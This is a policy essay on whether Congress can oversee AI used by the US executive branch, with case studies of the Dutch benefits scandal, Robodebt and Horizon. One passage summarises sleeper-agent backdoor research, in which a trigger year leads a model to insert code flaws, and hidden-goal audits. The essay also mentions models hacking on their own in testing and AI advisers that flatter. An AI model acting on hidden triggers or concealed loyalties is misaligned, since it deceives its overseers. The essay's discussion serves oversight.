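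In September 2025 US forces struck a boat near Venezuela a second time, and President Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Jack Goldsmith, who also studies presidential power, doubted that a model trained on Trump's statements would have made a better decision than the officials in charge. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and said the model would help least with such prominent decisions and make more difference in routine work that no political appointee has time to watch. He said it would be easy to build a system that scored every asylum application, and a president could adjust it to refuse nearly all of them or almost none.

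By the end of the conversation he was making a smaller claim, which is easier to defend and still enough to worry Congress. He said AI might be just the next advance in communications, as the telegraph was for Abraham Lincoln, but that even a president who was 10% more powerful would be "a massively big deal."

Most of the argument about refusals and leaks depends on more capable agents that can take over whole jobs. But the number of potential witnesses can fall even if agencies don't replace everyone. Rozenshtein says with Project Maven, a military program that uses AI to analyse video, 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. He offers this as an example of efficiency, but it also means 1,980 fewer people know enough about the work to object to it or tell a committee.

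The government may be slow to build the presidential model. Goldsmith said he was "very skeptical" that it had the competence to do so within five years, and Rozenshtein agreed that it couldn't build the all-encompassing version. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, thinks excessive risk management, rigid hierarchies and departments that don't work together hold agencies back more than any lack of interest does.

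Rozenshtein's main adoption figure, a ninefold rise in federal uses of generative AI in one year, also starts from a low base. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Reimagining Government Part 4 Transforming Capacity* traces the increase to a GAO count in which eleven agencies reported 32 uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

Some officials have much larger plans for AI. DOGE proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Slow adoption gives Congress time to prepare, but we can't infer from the pace how widely agencies will eventually use AI.

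### Does bureaucratic friction stop abuse?

Rozenshtein asks supporters of the unitary executive to consider that the slack, expert dissent and professional independence that slow a president down might be useful. He thinks this friction may protect the country from tyranny.

Friction also slows policies that are lawful and popular. In Statecraft's *How to Build State Capacity*, Jennifer Pahlka, who has worked on government technology for years, describes a "cascade of rigidity" in which a law loses much of its benefit as it passes through a risk-averse bureaucracy. Her example is new Air Force software for managing GPS satellites, which in 2014 was extremely late and far over budget. The delay didn't stop an improper presidential order or protect anyone's rights.

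Friction also doesn't reliably stop abuse. SHAMROCK, the NSA's telegram programme, ran for decades even though many people knew about it. South Korea is better evidence for friction, but that case covers a single night, and the president's aim was unusually obvious. An official who works on one small part of a surveillance programme may never see enough to object. Nobody has counted how often officials block illegal orders and how often they delay legal ones, and many refusals probably go unrecorded. From these cases, I expect friction to delay far more lawful policy than abuse, but it still has some value because the abuses it can interrupt are so serious.

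Delay also helps Congress less than it helped South Korea's National Assembly. The Assembly could require the president to lift martial law with a single majority vote. Congress can end a national emergency early only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Even if American officials slowed an unlawful programme for months, Congress might still lack the votes to end it.

### Is presidential control a bad thing?

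Many conservatives see civil servants' resistance to the president as the problem. Pestritto (2025), in *Government by the Unelected*, asks how administrators with immense power came to regard themselves as independent of the elected president. On this view, voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and they cannot vote out the civil servants who obstruct it. Goldsmith raised a similar point with Rozenshtein, asking why the result should be called dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law.

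Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to make AI follow the law reliably, and that people should imagine the same power in the hands of a president they oppose. He also mentioned a different view of democracy, in which the public's will emerges from a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service. Froomkin (2023), in *The Death of Administrative Law*, similarly reads the Constitution as creating an executive branch that deliberates, which would support Congress when it requires agencies to follow set procedures and give reasons.

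The accountability argument works well when a president has made a decision, but less well for the preference model, which is meant to answer questions the president has never considered. Decisions would rest on a program's guess about what the president would want, and whoever trained and adjusted the program could influence thousands of them without facing an election. The argument also doesn't favor the president over Congress, whose members are elected too. And voters can hold a president responsible for what the government's AI does only if someone can tell them what it did.

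The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) argues that automating the bureaucracy might even weaken a president's control over it. A president can fire an obstructive official but may not be able to find an old rule buried in software.

Records created by AI systems could help make up for the leaks Congress would lose. Forethought considers AI systems "much more auditable than humans," because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can check. If agencies kept such records, a committee might reconstruct months of work without finding a willing witness. But Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data. Someone also has to search the records, whereas leakers tell Congress about things it didn't know to ask about.

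### An AI adviser in the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, agrees with Rozenshtein that AI could concentrate power but disagrees about how. He expects the larger change to come from sending information up to the president, rather than sending the president's preferences down. He imagines a single system in the Oval Office that draws on classified and unclassified data through several specialised agents, perhaps one for each major department. In a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, a president could hear from human advisers and then ask the system to assess the options.

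He considers this inevitable, because company executives and federal employees already use AI and presidents won't want to fall behind them. It would be easier to introduce than Rozenshtein's version, because no agency would have to change how it works. It could also make a president less dependent on officials who bring bad news. DiNapoli warns that an AI adviser might flatter the president and create an echo chamber.

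Most of the government's rules on AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still limit the data the system could use to monitor people in the United States, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep some of its records. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could go further and fund the system only if it preserved the president's prompts and the system's answers and logs, but a president could still claim executive privilege over those records.

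## Do Congress and its watchdogs have the capacity to examine government AI?

In October 2026, two House Democrats asked for records like the ones DiNapoli describes. They acted after reports that the president had consulted Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, about the military operation in Venezuela (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s AI Chatbot Conversations*, 2026). They also wanted a closed-door briefing on how the White House keeps AI records, what its vendor contracts contain and how it secures the systems (Wilkinson, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, 2026).

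Garcia and Raskin were in the minority, so they could only request records. In January 2027 they are due to chair committees with subpoena power. If they obtain the records, people who work for Congress will have to interpret them.

### Fewer people than in 1980

GAO has about 3,200 employees, down from about 5,500 in 1980, according to The Contrarian's *The Senate Cannot Allow Partisanship at the GAO*. The number of analysts and auditors has fallen less steeply, from at least 3,600 to about 2,500. The Congressional Research Service has about half the staff it had in 1980. These figures come from an opinion piece that argues Congress should hire more people, though it also credits modern technology with helping GAO keep up. GAO will probably shrink further because of budget limits, according to The Contrarian's *Congress Can’t Let the President Muzzle Its Watchdog*.

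Headcount is only a rough guide to whether GAO can examine AI. An auditor without technical training can check whether an agency wrote the impact assessment that OMB requires, but judging whether the agency's tests would have caught a dangerous error requires knowing how AI systems fail. Some obstacles would also remain however many staff GAO had. For example, two of the six agencies in its audit of DOGE never responded to its requests.

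Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies, and its experts wrote about 750 studies on subjects from defence to energy. Although a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats supervised OTA, Republicans ended its funding after winning both chambers in the 1994 elections, and it closed in 1995. They also cut House committee staff by about a third. Republicans presented the closure as a saving in Congress's own budget. The Contrarian blames ideology, claiming that OTA's facts contradicted the new majority's beliefs.

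### What congressional staff do with AI

Congress has been cautious about using AI itself. The House barred its staff from using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in 2024 and reversed the ban in 2025. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman report that congressional offices now mostly use the same commercial AI products as the public. Staff use them for background research, bill summaries, and first drafts of memos and letters.

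That probably saves time, but none of those tasks involves examining an agency. A small staff would gain more from software that could search 100,000 agency documents for the few that matter, but the staff would still need the documents, which a chatbot subscription doesn't provide.

Dillingham and colleagues also worry that chatbots could influence policy. When a staffer asks for policy options, the chatbot has to list one option first, and it selects which evidence to mention. Offices in every branch rely on the same few models, so a slight bias in one of them could affect thousands of memos. If an agency and the committee that oversees it use the same model, the committee's staff may also miss what the agency missed.

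### The inspectors general

Inspectors general are better placed than GAO to examine an agency's AI because they work inside the agency. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once early in his second term, and he later dismissed others. FEDweek puts the total at nearly two dozen.

The dismissal emails cited "changing priorities." A federal judge found that the president had broken the law by not notifying Congress in advance, but she didn't reinstate any of the inspectors general. Even if she had, the president could have given proper notice and dismissed them again. The notice requirement can delay a dismissal and force the president to explain it, but it can't prevent it.

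Congress may find it hard to give inspectors general stronger protection from removal. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, according to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026). Inspectors general have less independence from the president than those officials did, so a law that let the president fire them only for misconduct would probably face the same objection.

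John Roth, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, thinks the dismissals have also intimidated the inspectors general who remain. In *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026), he notes that the president fired the foreign aid agency's inspector general days after that office reported on harm from the administration's actions. Roth adds that the president has cut the budgets of many inspector general offices and appointed people whose backgrounds cast doubt on their independence.

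Inspectors general at Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than they averaged in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026). Smaller budgets could explain the drop just as well as fear, and the number of reports doesn't show how thorough they are.

The VA's inspector general, Cheryl Mason, was a senior adviser to the VA secretary before Trump chose her to replace the inspector general he had fired. Her office nevertheless produced the critical report on clinical staff's use of AI chat tools. An inspector general with ties to the administration can therefore do useful work on AI, at least when the subject is patient safety. Criticizing a surveillance system that the president cares about would be harder.

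The administration has also defunded the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which sets standards for all 73 offices, reviews their work and investigates inspectors general accused of misconduct. An OMB spokesman justified this by calling inspectors general corrupt and partisan. In the summer of 2026, the House Oversight Committee approved a bill to abolish the council and give many of its duties to OMB. OMB also writes the rules for federal AI and presses agencies to adopt it faster, so the bill would have it coordinate the inspectors general who check its own policy.

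That bill expires in early January unless it becomes law first. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that former leaders of the council have proposed their own reforms to protect its independence. FEDweek describes a narrower bill that would require agencies and contractors to answer an inspector general within 60 days. Those who failed to without a valid reason could lose their jobs or contracts. This requirement could help inspectors general examine AI, because the vendor often holds the records they need.

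### The vacancy at the top of GAO

GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, a 35-year veteran of GAO, has run it since. On 16 November 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to lead the agency.

By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three candidates to the president to lead GAO. The last search took more than a year, but this time members had 24 hours to suggest names, according to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026). The commission never met, as Gary Peters, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, complains in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Dodaro and his predecessor, David Walker, argued that the law requires the commission's list. James Lankford, a Republican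 on the committee, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but wasn't "completely sure they followed the entire spirit."

Ueland's boss, OMB director Russell Vought, once said that GAO "shouldn't exist." The White House holds that a legislative branch agency's findings do not bind it. GAO has found 12 cases in which OMB unlawfully withheld money that Congress had approved. Ueland said he had avoided reading the reports on those cases so that he would not prejudge them, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). Unlike Vought, he thinks GAO should exist, and he promised to resist interference and take advice on when to recuse himself. He also knows Congress well because he spent much of his career working for Senate Republicans.

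As comptroller general, Ueland would decide how hard to press OMB, his old office, for answers, including whether to sue for its records. OMB declined to meet GAO's auditors when they were cataloguing the federal rules on AI. Ueland has also favoured a use of AI that Congress might want to examine. At an event in April 2026, he suggested that AI could review executive orders and budget office memos to keep the government's work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent," according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. That resembles a modest version of the preference model that Rozenshtein imagines.

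The Senate committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, with every Democrat opposed. The day before, 540 former GAO employees had asked the Senate to start again. They warned that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, it will dismiss even GAO's strongest evidence. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, praised GAO's objectivity but said that waste and fraud had grown under Dodaro because Congress ignored the agency's recommendations.

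Republicans want to confirm Ueland before they lose the Senate in January. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has refused to let his party include Ueland in a single vote on many nominees. The Senate would therefore have to take time to consider him separately. If it confirms him, his term will run until 2041.

### What the new majority plans to investigate

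Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. From 3 January their chairs can call witnesses and issue subpoenas. Democrats can't easily pass new limits on executive branch AI over a veto, because an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

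Garcia, who expects to lead the House Oversight Committee, has so far named four subjects for investigation, and government AI is not one of them. The four are the Trump family's businesses, abuses in immigration enforcement, corporate donors to the White House ballroom, and the Jeffrey Epstein files (RTTNews, *Incoming House Oversight Chair Names 4 Targets For Investigations*, 2026).

When Democrats do discuss AI, they mostly focus on the companies that build it. House Democrats want to investigate those companies after advanced models carried out hacks on their own during testing, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about their plans, and many of the recent ones concern the chipmaker Nvidia and its sales to China.

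In November, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 colleagues wrote to 12 technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security, including Palantir and Clearview AI, about their contracts and how they handle data. Ramirez wants to chair the subcommittee that oversees the department. Asking vendors is a sensible way to get information when an agency won't cooperate, but a vendor that wants to keep its contract has reason to say as little as possible.

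Two other signs are more promising. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is likely to chair the Senate's governmental affairs committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Adam Smith, the likely chair of the House Armed Services Committee, wants to bring back its subcommittee for oversight and investigations. The AI inventories leave out the Defense Department, so a subcommittee with staff and clearances could give Congress information about military AI that the inventories don't.

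### Missing expertise or missing will?

Congress can fail to examine government AI because it doesn't know how or because its leaders don't want to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability in which an overseer must be able to observe what an institution does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. Expertise helps an overseer observe and ask good questions, but imposing consequences depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act.

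Even people with the expertise to examine a program may be unable to do so, as Rost's example of COMPAS shows. Some American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Anyone with statistical training could check the program if the vendor disclosed its method, but the vendor treats the method as a trade secret, and no authority systematically investigates the program's errors.

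Much of Congress's recent record also seems to reflect unwillingness to investigate more than a lack of expertise. House Republicans voted to block Democrats' inquiries into DOGE in 2025, and more technical staff would not have changed those votes. POGO's *Where Is Congress?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that Congress already has the powers it needs and chooses not to use them. The complaint about ignored recommendations from Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for government affairs, supports the same view.

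Snider had to search for leads when he investigated the NSA for the Church Committee. The Democrats who take over in January could also be keen to investigate but unsure where to start, in their case because they have a list of 3,611 AI uses and can't tell which deserves a subpoena.

More expertise could also make Congress somewhat more willing to investigate. A technologist who can turn an obscure log into a clear account of people losing their benefits gives a committee chair a reason to hold a hearing.

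### A tester outside the executive branch

Dillingham and colleagues point to a conflict of interest in how the government tests frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI. The federal bodies able to do this testing, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA, all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign government, but much less reason to check whether it secretly favours the president.

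The executive branch also has leverage over the companies. It buys their products, decides on export licences for the chips they need and can bring antitrust cases against them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A company might tilt its model towards the president's views without being asked, because it expects this to win contracts. Dillingham and colleagues give no example of an administration requesting such a model. The closest precedent they offer is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts, and the Supreme Court never decided whether that was lawful.

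One proposed remedy is an independent technical team, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment. The team would have legal authority to test the models the government uses and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public.

The team's access to AI models would matter more than where it is housed. In one experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the hidden trigger failed. In another, auditors searched for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. They found it only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. A team that could only question the model did not find it.

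Those results count against another of their suggestions, that independent researchers start testing the public versions of these models while Congress decides. Outsiders who can only ask the models questions might detect crude political bias, but they would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty. An agency may also have modified its version of the model.

Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would be the simplest option to enact, because Congress never repealed the law that created it and would only need to fund it. The old OTA studied whole technologies and did not test particular systems, so a new one would need different staff and a clear right to examine the models. It would add expertise that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) may lack, but its reports would be as easy to ignore as GAO's.

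### O'Keefe's research office

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) suggests a Congressional AI Research Office, which he designed with OTA's fate in mind. The office would support a larger plan under which Congress would approve some high-risk uses of AI in advance. It would have permanent technical experts, as OTA did. It would also have separate majority and minority staff, like a committee, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority's share.

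The staff would run some of its own tests and check the scientific quality of tests by agencies and outside groups. Members of Congress could try out prototypes in a secure setting. Staff with security clearances would use secure computers to assess classified systems. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to rely on the executive branch's evaluators for this.

If the staff were divided by party, two teams could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions, and members would believe whichever they preferred. The former GAO employees say that their agency, by contrast, gives both parties "a shared factual foundation when political claims conflict."

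There is still a good argument for giving each party its own experts. Lawmakers are more likely to trust advice from people who work for them, and a new majority has less reason to abolish an office where its own experts work. The minority would also keep its experts when the president's allies control Congress, which is when oversight is most likely to lapse. Those experts could warn the public about a dangerous system, though they couldn't subpoena its records.

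O'Keefe accepts that these resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber." The office he proposes would mainly fix the lack of expertise. The approval rule would do more to address the lack of will. Inaction would no longer favour the president, because the executive branch could not use the AI until Congress approved it.

Creating the office would probably require a law, which the president could veto. Committees can start sooner by hiring technologists within their existing budgets, as Hassan is doing. They could lend those staff to one another for investigations, although a committee might lose them if party control changes.

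### Can a vendor equip its customer's overseers?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products for oversight bodies in democratic governments over the following year. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes pilot tools that would let reviewers examine what went into an AI-assisted decision, what came out and which software tools the AI used. Staff at GAO or an intelligence committee could learn a lot from working with such records.

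But OpenAI also sells AI to the agencies that these bodies oversee. It was one of the four companies in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, and could earn up to 40 times as much from that deal as it is spending on the programme. If an OpenAI model caused harm, investigators who learned the work on OpenAI's tools, with help from its engineers, might be slower to suspect the model or less able to see its faults. Once the credits run out, an oversight body that has built its methods around the tools will have to pay for them or develop new methods.

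OpenAI has anticipated some of this, saying that the institutions will control the evidence and findings and that OpenAI itself should not oversee the government. It also promises tools that work with other companies' models "where feasible," which leaves OpenAI to judge what is feasible. Only authorised officials will see the findings, so the public would have to trust those officials to act on what they learn.

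The programme could help a committee or watchdog that already wants to investigate, but it gives a reluctant one no reason to begin. GAO could reduce the conflict of interest by accepting the training and buying its tools separately. When GAO examines an OpenAI system, it could use another company's model to read the records and hire people with no ties to OpenAI to check the results.

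## What have other legislatures learned from automated government decisions?

The Dutch, Australian and British parliaments have all investigated cases in which government bodies ruined people's lives while relying on faulty software or crude formulas. None of the cases involved AI agents. The Dutch tax office used simple risk scores to pick out possible fraudsters, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared two sets of income figures, and Britain's Post Office used an accounting program called Horizon. These cases are still the best available evidence on when a legislature notices such a problem and what it can do about it.

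### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped the childcare benefits of tens of thousands of parents and told them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over a tiny mistake. Families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

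People disagree about how much to blame software for the Dutch benefits scandal. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that algorithms played a central role in identifying the supposed fraudsters. But NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes a witness who insisted that the decisions were not automated and that someone had made them on purpose. Both could be right if a risk score flagged a family and an official then applied the rules as harshly as possible.

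The Dutch National Ombudsman, who investigates citizens' complaints, had been publishing warnings about the government's fraud policy since 2010, but the cabinet and parliament did little about them. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, did more to expose the affair, using internal documents. "It all started with Eva," says the journalist Jan Kleinnijenhuis in *The exhibition texts in English*, from the Belasting & Douane Museum (the Dutch tax and customs museum).

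The affair became public in 2018. In 2019 the highest administrative court, which had enforced the repayment rules strictly for years, began to consider whether a repayment was proportionate, according to Verfassungsblog (2021). Parliament set up an inquiry into the benefit in July 2020. The inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), that December, and the government fell a month later.

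MPs then asked the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, why the checks had failed. It criticised a culture of holding back information, according to DutchNews.nl's *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings* (2021). It also concluded that the rule of law had eventually worked. That conclusion is generous, because the correction came nine years after the Ombudsman's first warnings.

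A second parliamentary inquiry questioned witnesses under oath in 40 public hearings in 2023. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed all three branches of government. MPs had passed badly drafted laws, failed to fix them and joined journalists in demanding a tougher line on fraud. Better information might not have helped much while MPs themselves wanted a tough approach. The report warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow" and recommended more support for MPs and a larger budget for the data protection authority.

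*Netherlands* (2026), a survey of the country's rules, reports that as of early 2026 no national Dutch law defined automated administrative decisions. The government has compensated 44,000 people as victims of the benefits scandal, but insiders told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, as reported in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If the insiders are right, the mistake cost at least €600 million, because each person received €30,000 or more.

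### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme used annual income figures from the tax office. It divided each person's annual wages by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job and claimed benefits from January. The formula spread those earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which they earned nothing, so they appeared to have cheated. They then had to prove they hadn't, or repay the money.

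Legal advice in 2014 warned that averaging might not comply with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) summarises findings that the proposal sent to the Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2016 the government automated the process, which let officials send about 20,000 debt notices a week, as many as they had previously sent in a year.

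By early 2017 journalists had reported many false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Officials at first didn't mention the 2014 advice. They later handed it over but falsely claimed that it concerned an earlier version of the scheme, and they withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have exposed the lie. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, had doubts about the department's legal position, but his final report left out the draft's questions about legality, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). In April he wrongly found that the scheme complied with the law, even though he had the 2014 advice.

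In June 2017, a Senate committee recommended pausing the scheme, but the government ignored the recommendation and continued until November 2019, when the Federal Court ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt. The Solicitor-General had advised the government that September that parts of the method were unlawful. By November, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

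The committee opened another inquiry in December 2019 and asked for the legal advice. The minister refused, claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest. The Australian Senate ordered the government to answer, and the committee repeated its demands in several interim reports, according to the Senate's own history of the inquiry. After ten hearings, the committee published its final report in May 2022. Its only recommendation was a royal commission, an independent inquiry that can compel evidence. The government that took office that month agreed.

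The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that agencies tell people when decisions are automated and let independent experts examine the algorithms, and it asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. It also recommended that the law require agency heads to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the agency under investigation.

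The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the changes to budget proposals and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. Progress on automation looks slower. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). She was responding to the commission's finding that two former officials had acted corruptly, one by misleading the Ombudsman. Neither will be prosecuted, because the commission cannot use their key admissions in a criminal trial.

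### Horizon

The Post Office is a state-owned British company, but independent postmasters run nearly all its branches. It began installing the Horizon software in 1999, and postmasters were reporting errors by 2000. Horizon made it look as though money was missing, and the postmasters' contracts made them responsible for any shortfall.

The Post Office also used its own investigators and lawyers to prosecute many subpostmasters in cases where it was the supposed victim. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (Evennett, 2024) gives the government's estimate of 983 convictions, including 283 that other prosecutors obtained with Post Office evidence.

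Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* says the magazine first exposed the Horizon problem in 2009, with the stories of seven postmasters. Postmasters formed a campaign group that year, and MPs took up their cause. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight, which reported faults in Horizon the following year. The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme for postmasters with complaints.

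On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons' Business, Innovation and Skills Committee questioned both sides about the scheme. Ian Henderson of Second Sight said that the Post Office had blocked his access to its prosecution files for the past year. He had also asked for emails from 2008 but received those from 2009. Nadhim Zahawi, an MP, repeatedly asked the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, whether she would hand over the files. "I am not able to answer your question," she said, because she didn't know the details. Nobody on the group running the scheme had a background in IT.

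The Post Office had better evidence than it gave the investigators. Nine months earlier, a report by the accountancy firm Deloitte had shown that remote access to postmasters' accounts was possible, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chronology of Key Events and Projects*. Someone other than the postmaster might therefore have been able to change a branch's figures. The Post Office later kept the report out of court by claiming legal privilege.

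After the hearing, the committee's chairman wrote to the minister responsible that mediation was not working as intended (*Letter from MP Adrian Bailey to Rt Hon Vince Cable*, 2015). The Post Office dismissed Second Sight and closed the scheme that year. A group of 555 claimants, most of them postmasters, sued the Post Office, which spent more than £100 million fighting them. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original Horizon had bugs and was not robust enough. The claimants had to give £31 million of their settlement to the company that had financed their case.

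The convictions took longer to undo. In January 2024, days after a television drama made the scandal famous, ministers promised to quash them all, and Parliament passed a law to do so that May. A public inquiry concluded in July 2025 that senior staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, as Payne reports in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (2025). The inquiry had still not published its final report in late November 2026, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

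In October 2026 the government accepted a Commons committee's recommendation for an independent investigation of the software that Post Office branches used before Horizon. By then the government had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 postmasters, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

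### Who raised the alarm?

| | Harm began | Early warnings | Committee investigation | Turning point in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | 2004 | Ombudsman, from 2010 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Legal advice, 2014; journalists, by early 2017 | 2017 | 2019 |
| Horizon | 1999 | Postmasters, from 2000 | 2015 | 2019 |

Victims, their lawyers and journalists did most of the work of uncovering these problems, and routine parliamentary oversight uncovered none of them. Court rulings did more than committee reports to force a change. The complaints were what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire alarms, and some continued for a decade.

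Courts and watchdogs were not very reliable either. British courts convicted the postmasters, and Dutch judges upheld the repayments for years. The Dutch Ombudsman warned about the problem early, but nobody acted. Australia's Ombudsman also investigated early but cleared the scheme.

The Australian senators responded fastest, calling for a pause within two years of the scheme's launch. Their call made little difference because they could only recommend a pause. In the same position, Congress could do more by denying the scheme money, although the president could veto that.

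These cases can't show how often routine oversight succeeds. When a committee or auditor catches a bad formula in its first month, it prevents a scandal, and few people outside the agency hear about it.

### What Dutch auditors did next

The Netherlands Court of Audit, roughly the Dutch counterpart of GAO, has tried to find problems before victims do. In 2021 it published *Understanding algorithms*, which set out a framework for auditing an algorithm from five perspectives and tested the framework on three algorithms the government used. The court concluded that an algorithm doesn't have to be a black box.

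The Netherlands Court of Audit's next step was a broad survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), in which 70 government organisations listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 120 were in regular use. The organisations had not weighed risks against benefits for more than half the systems. The police had the most systems, with 23. The survey left out military and intelligence systems, as the US inventory does, and officials' casual use of chatbots, according to NL Times (2024).

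Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, appeared in the public algorithm register that the government had introduced after the benefits affair. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that agencies don't have to register every system, so some of the omissions may be legitimate. But the auditors found that agencies had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, which would spare them the stricter European Union rules. An agency that understates a system's risk can avoid those rules and make the system's absence from the register look legitimate. American agencies have a similar incentive to argue that AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

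The US inventory lists thousands of AI uses, but a congressional aide often can't tell from it what safeguards they have. The Dutch register was missing most of the systems in 2024, so an MP who relied on it would not have known they existed.

Local oversight is even weaker. According to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), Dutch councillors doubt that they know enough about AI, and the few local audit bodies that have examined it have done so only occasionally.

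A survey like the Court of Audit's can quickly show where nobody has assessed the risks. It probably wouldn't have caught Robodebt, because such a survey relies on agencies' own reports, and the officials in charge of Robodebt told their own watchdog that the scheme was lawful. Testing individual algorithms is more likely to catch such a scheme, but doing so three at a time takes years unless software can do some of the checking continuously.

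### What carries over to AI agents?

Robodebt's formula was simple enough to check with a payslip and a calculator. It made the same mistake for everyone whose income varied, so victims could recognise their case in a newspaper story, and one court ruling could undermine hundreds of thousands of debts. An AI agent that reads each file and weighs the evidence might make a different mistake each time. Its victims would find it harder to see what they had in common, and a judge who found one decision unlawful might learn little about the rest.

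Victims in all three cases also knew something had happened to them, because someone was demanding money. An agent that searches private messages for a security agency, or ranks people for investigation, may harm people who never find out, so Congress can't expect casework to reveal that kind of mistake.

Other lessons don't depend on the type of software. For much of the time Horizon was in use, postmasters could look back through only 42 days of their own records. Henderson told MPs that corrections from head office often arrived about three months after the transaction, although a Post Office executive said they normally came sooner. Even a perfect record of what an AI agent did would be useless to someone who received the decision after the agency had deleted the record.

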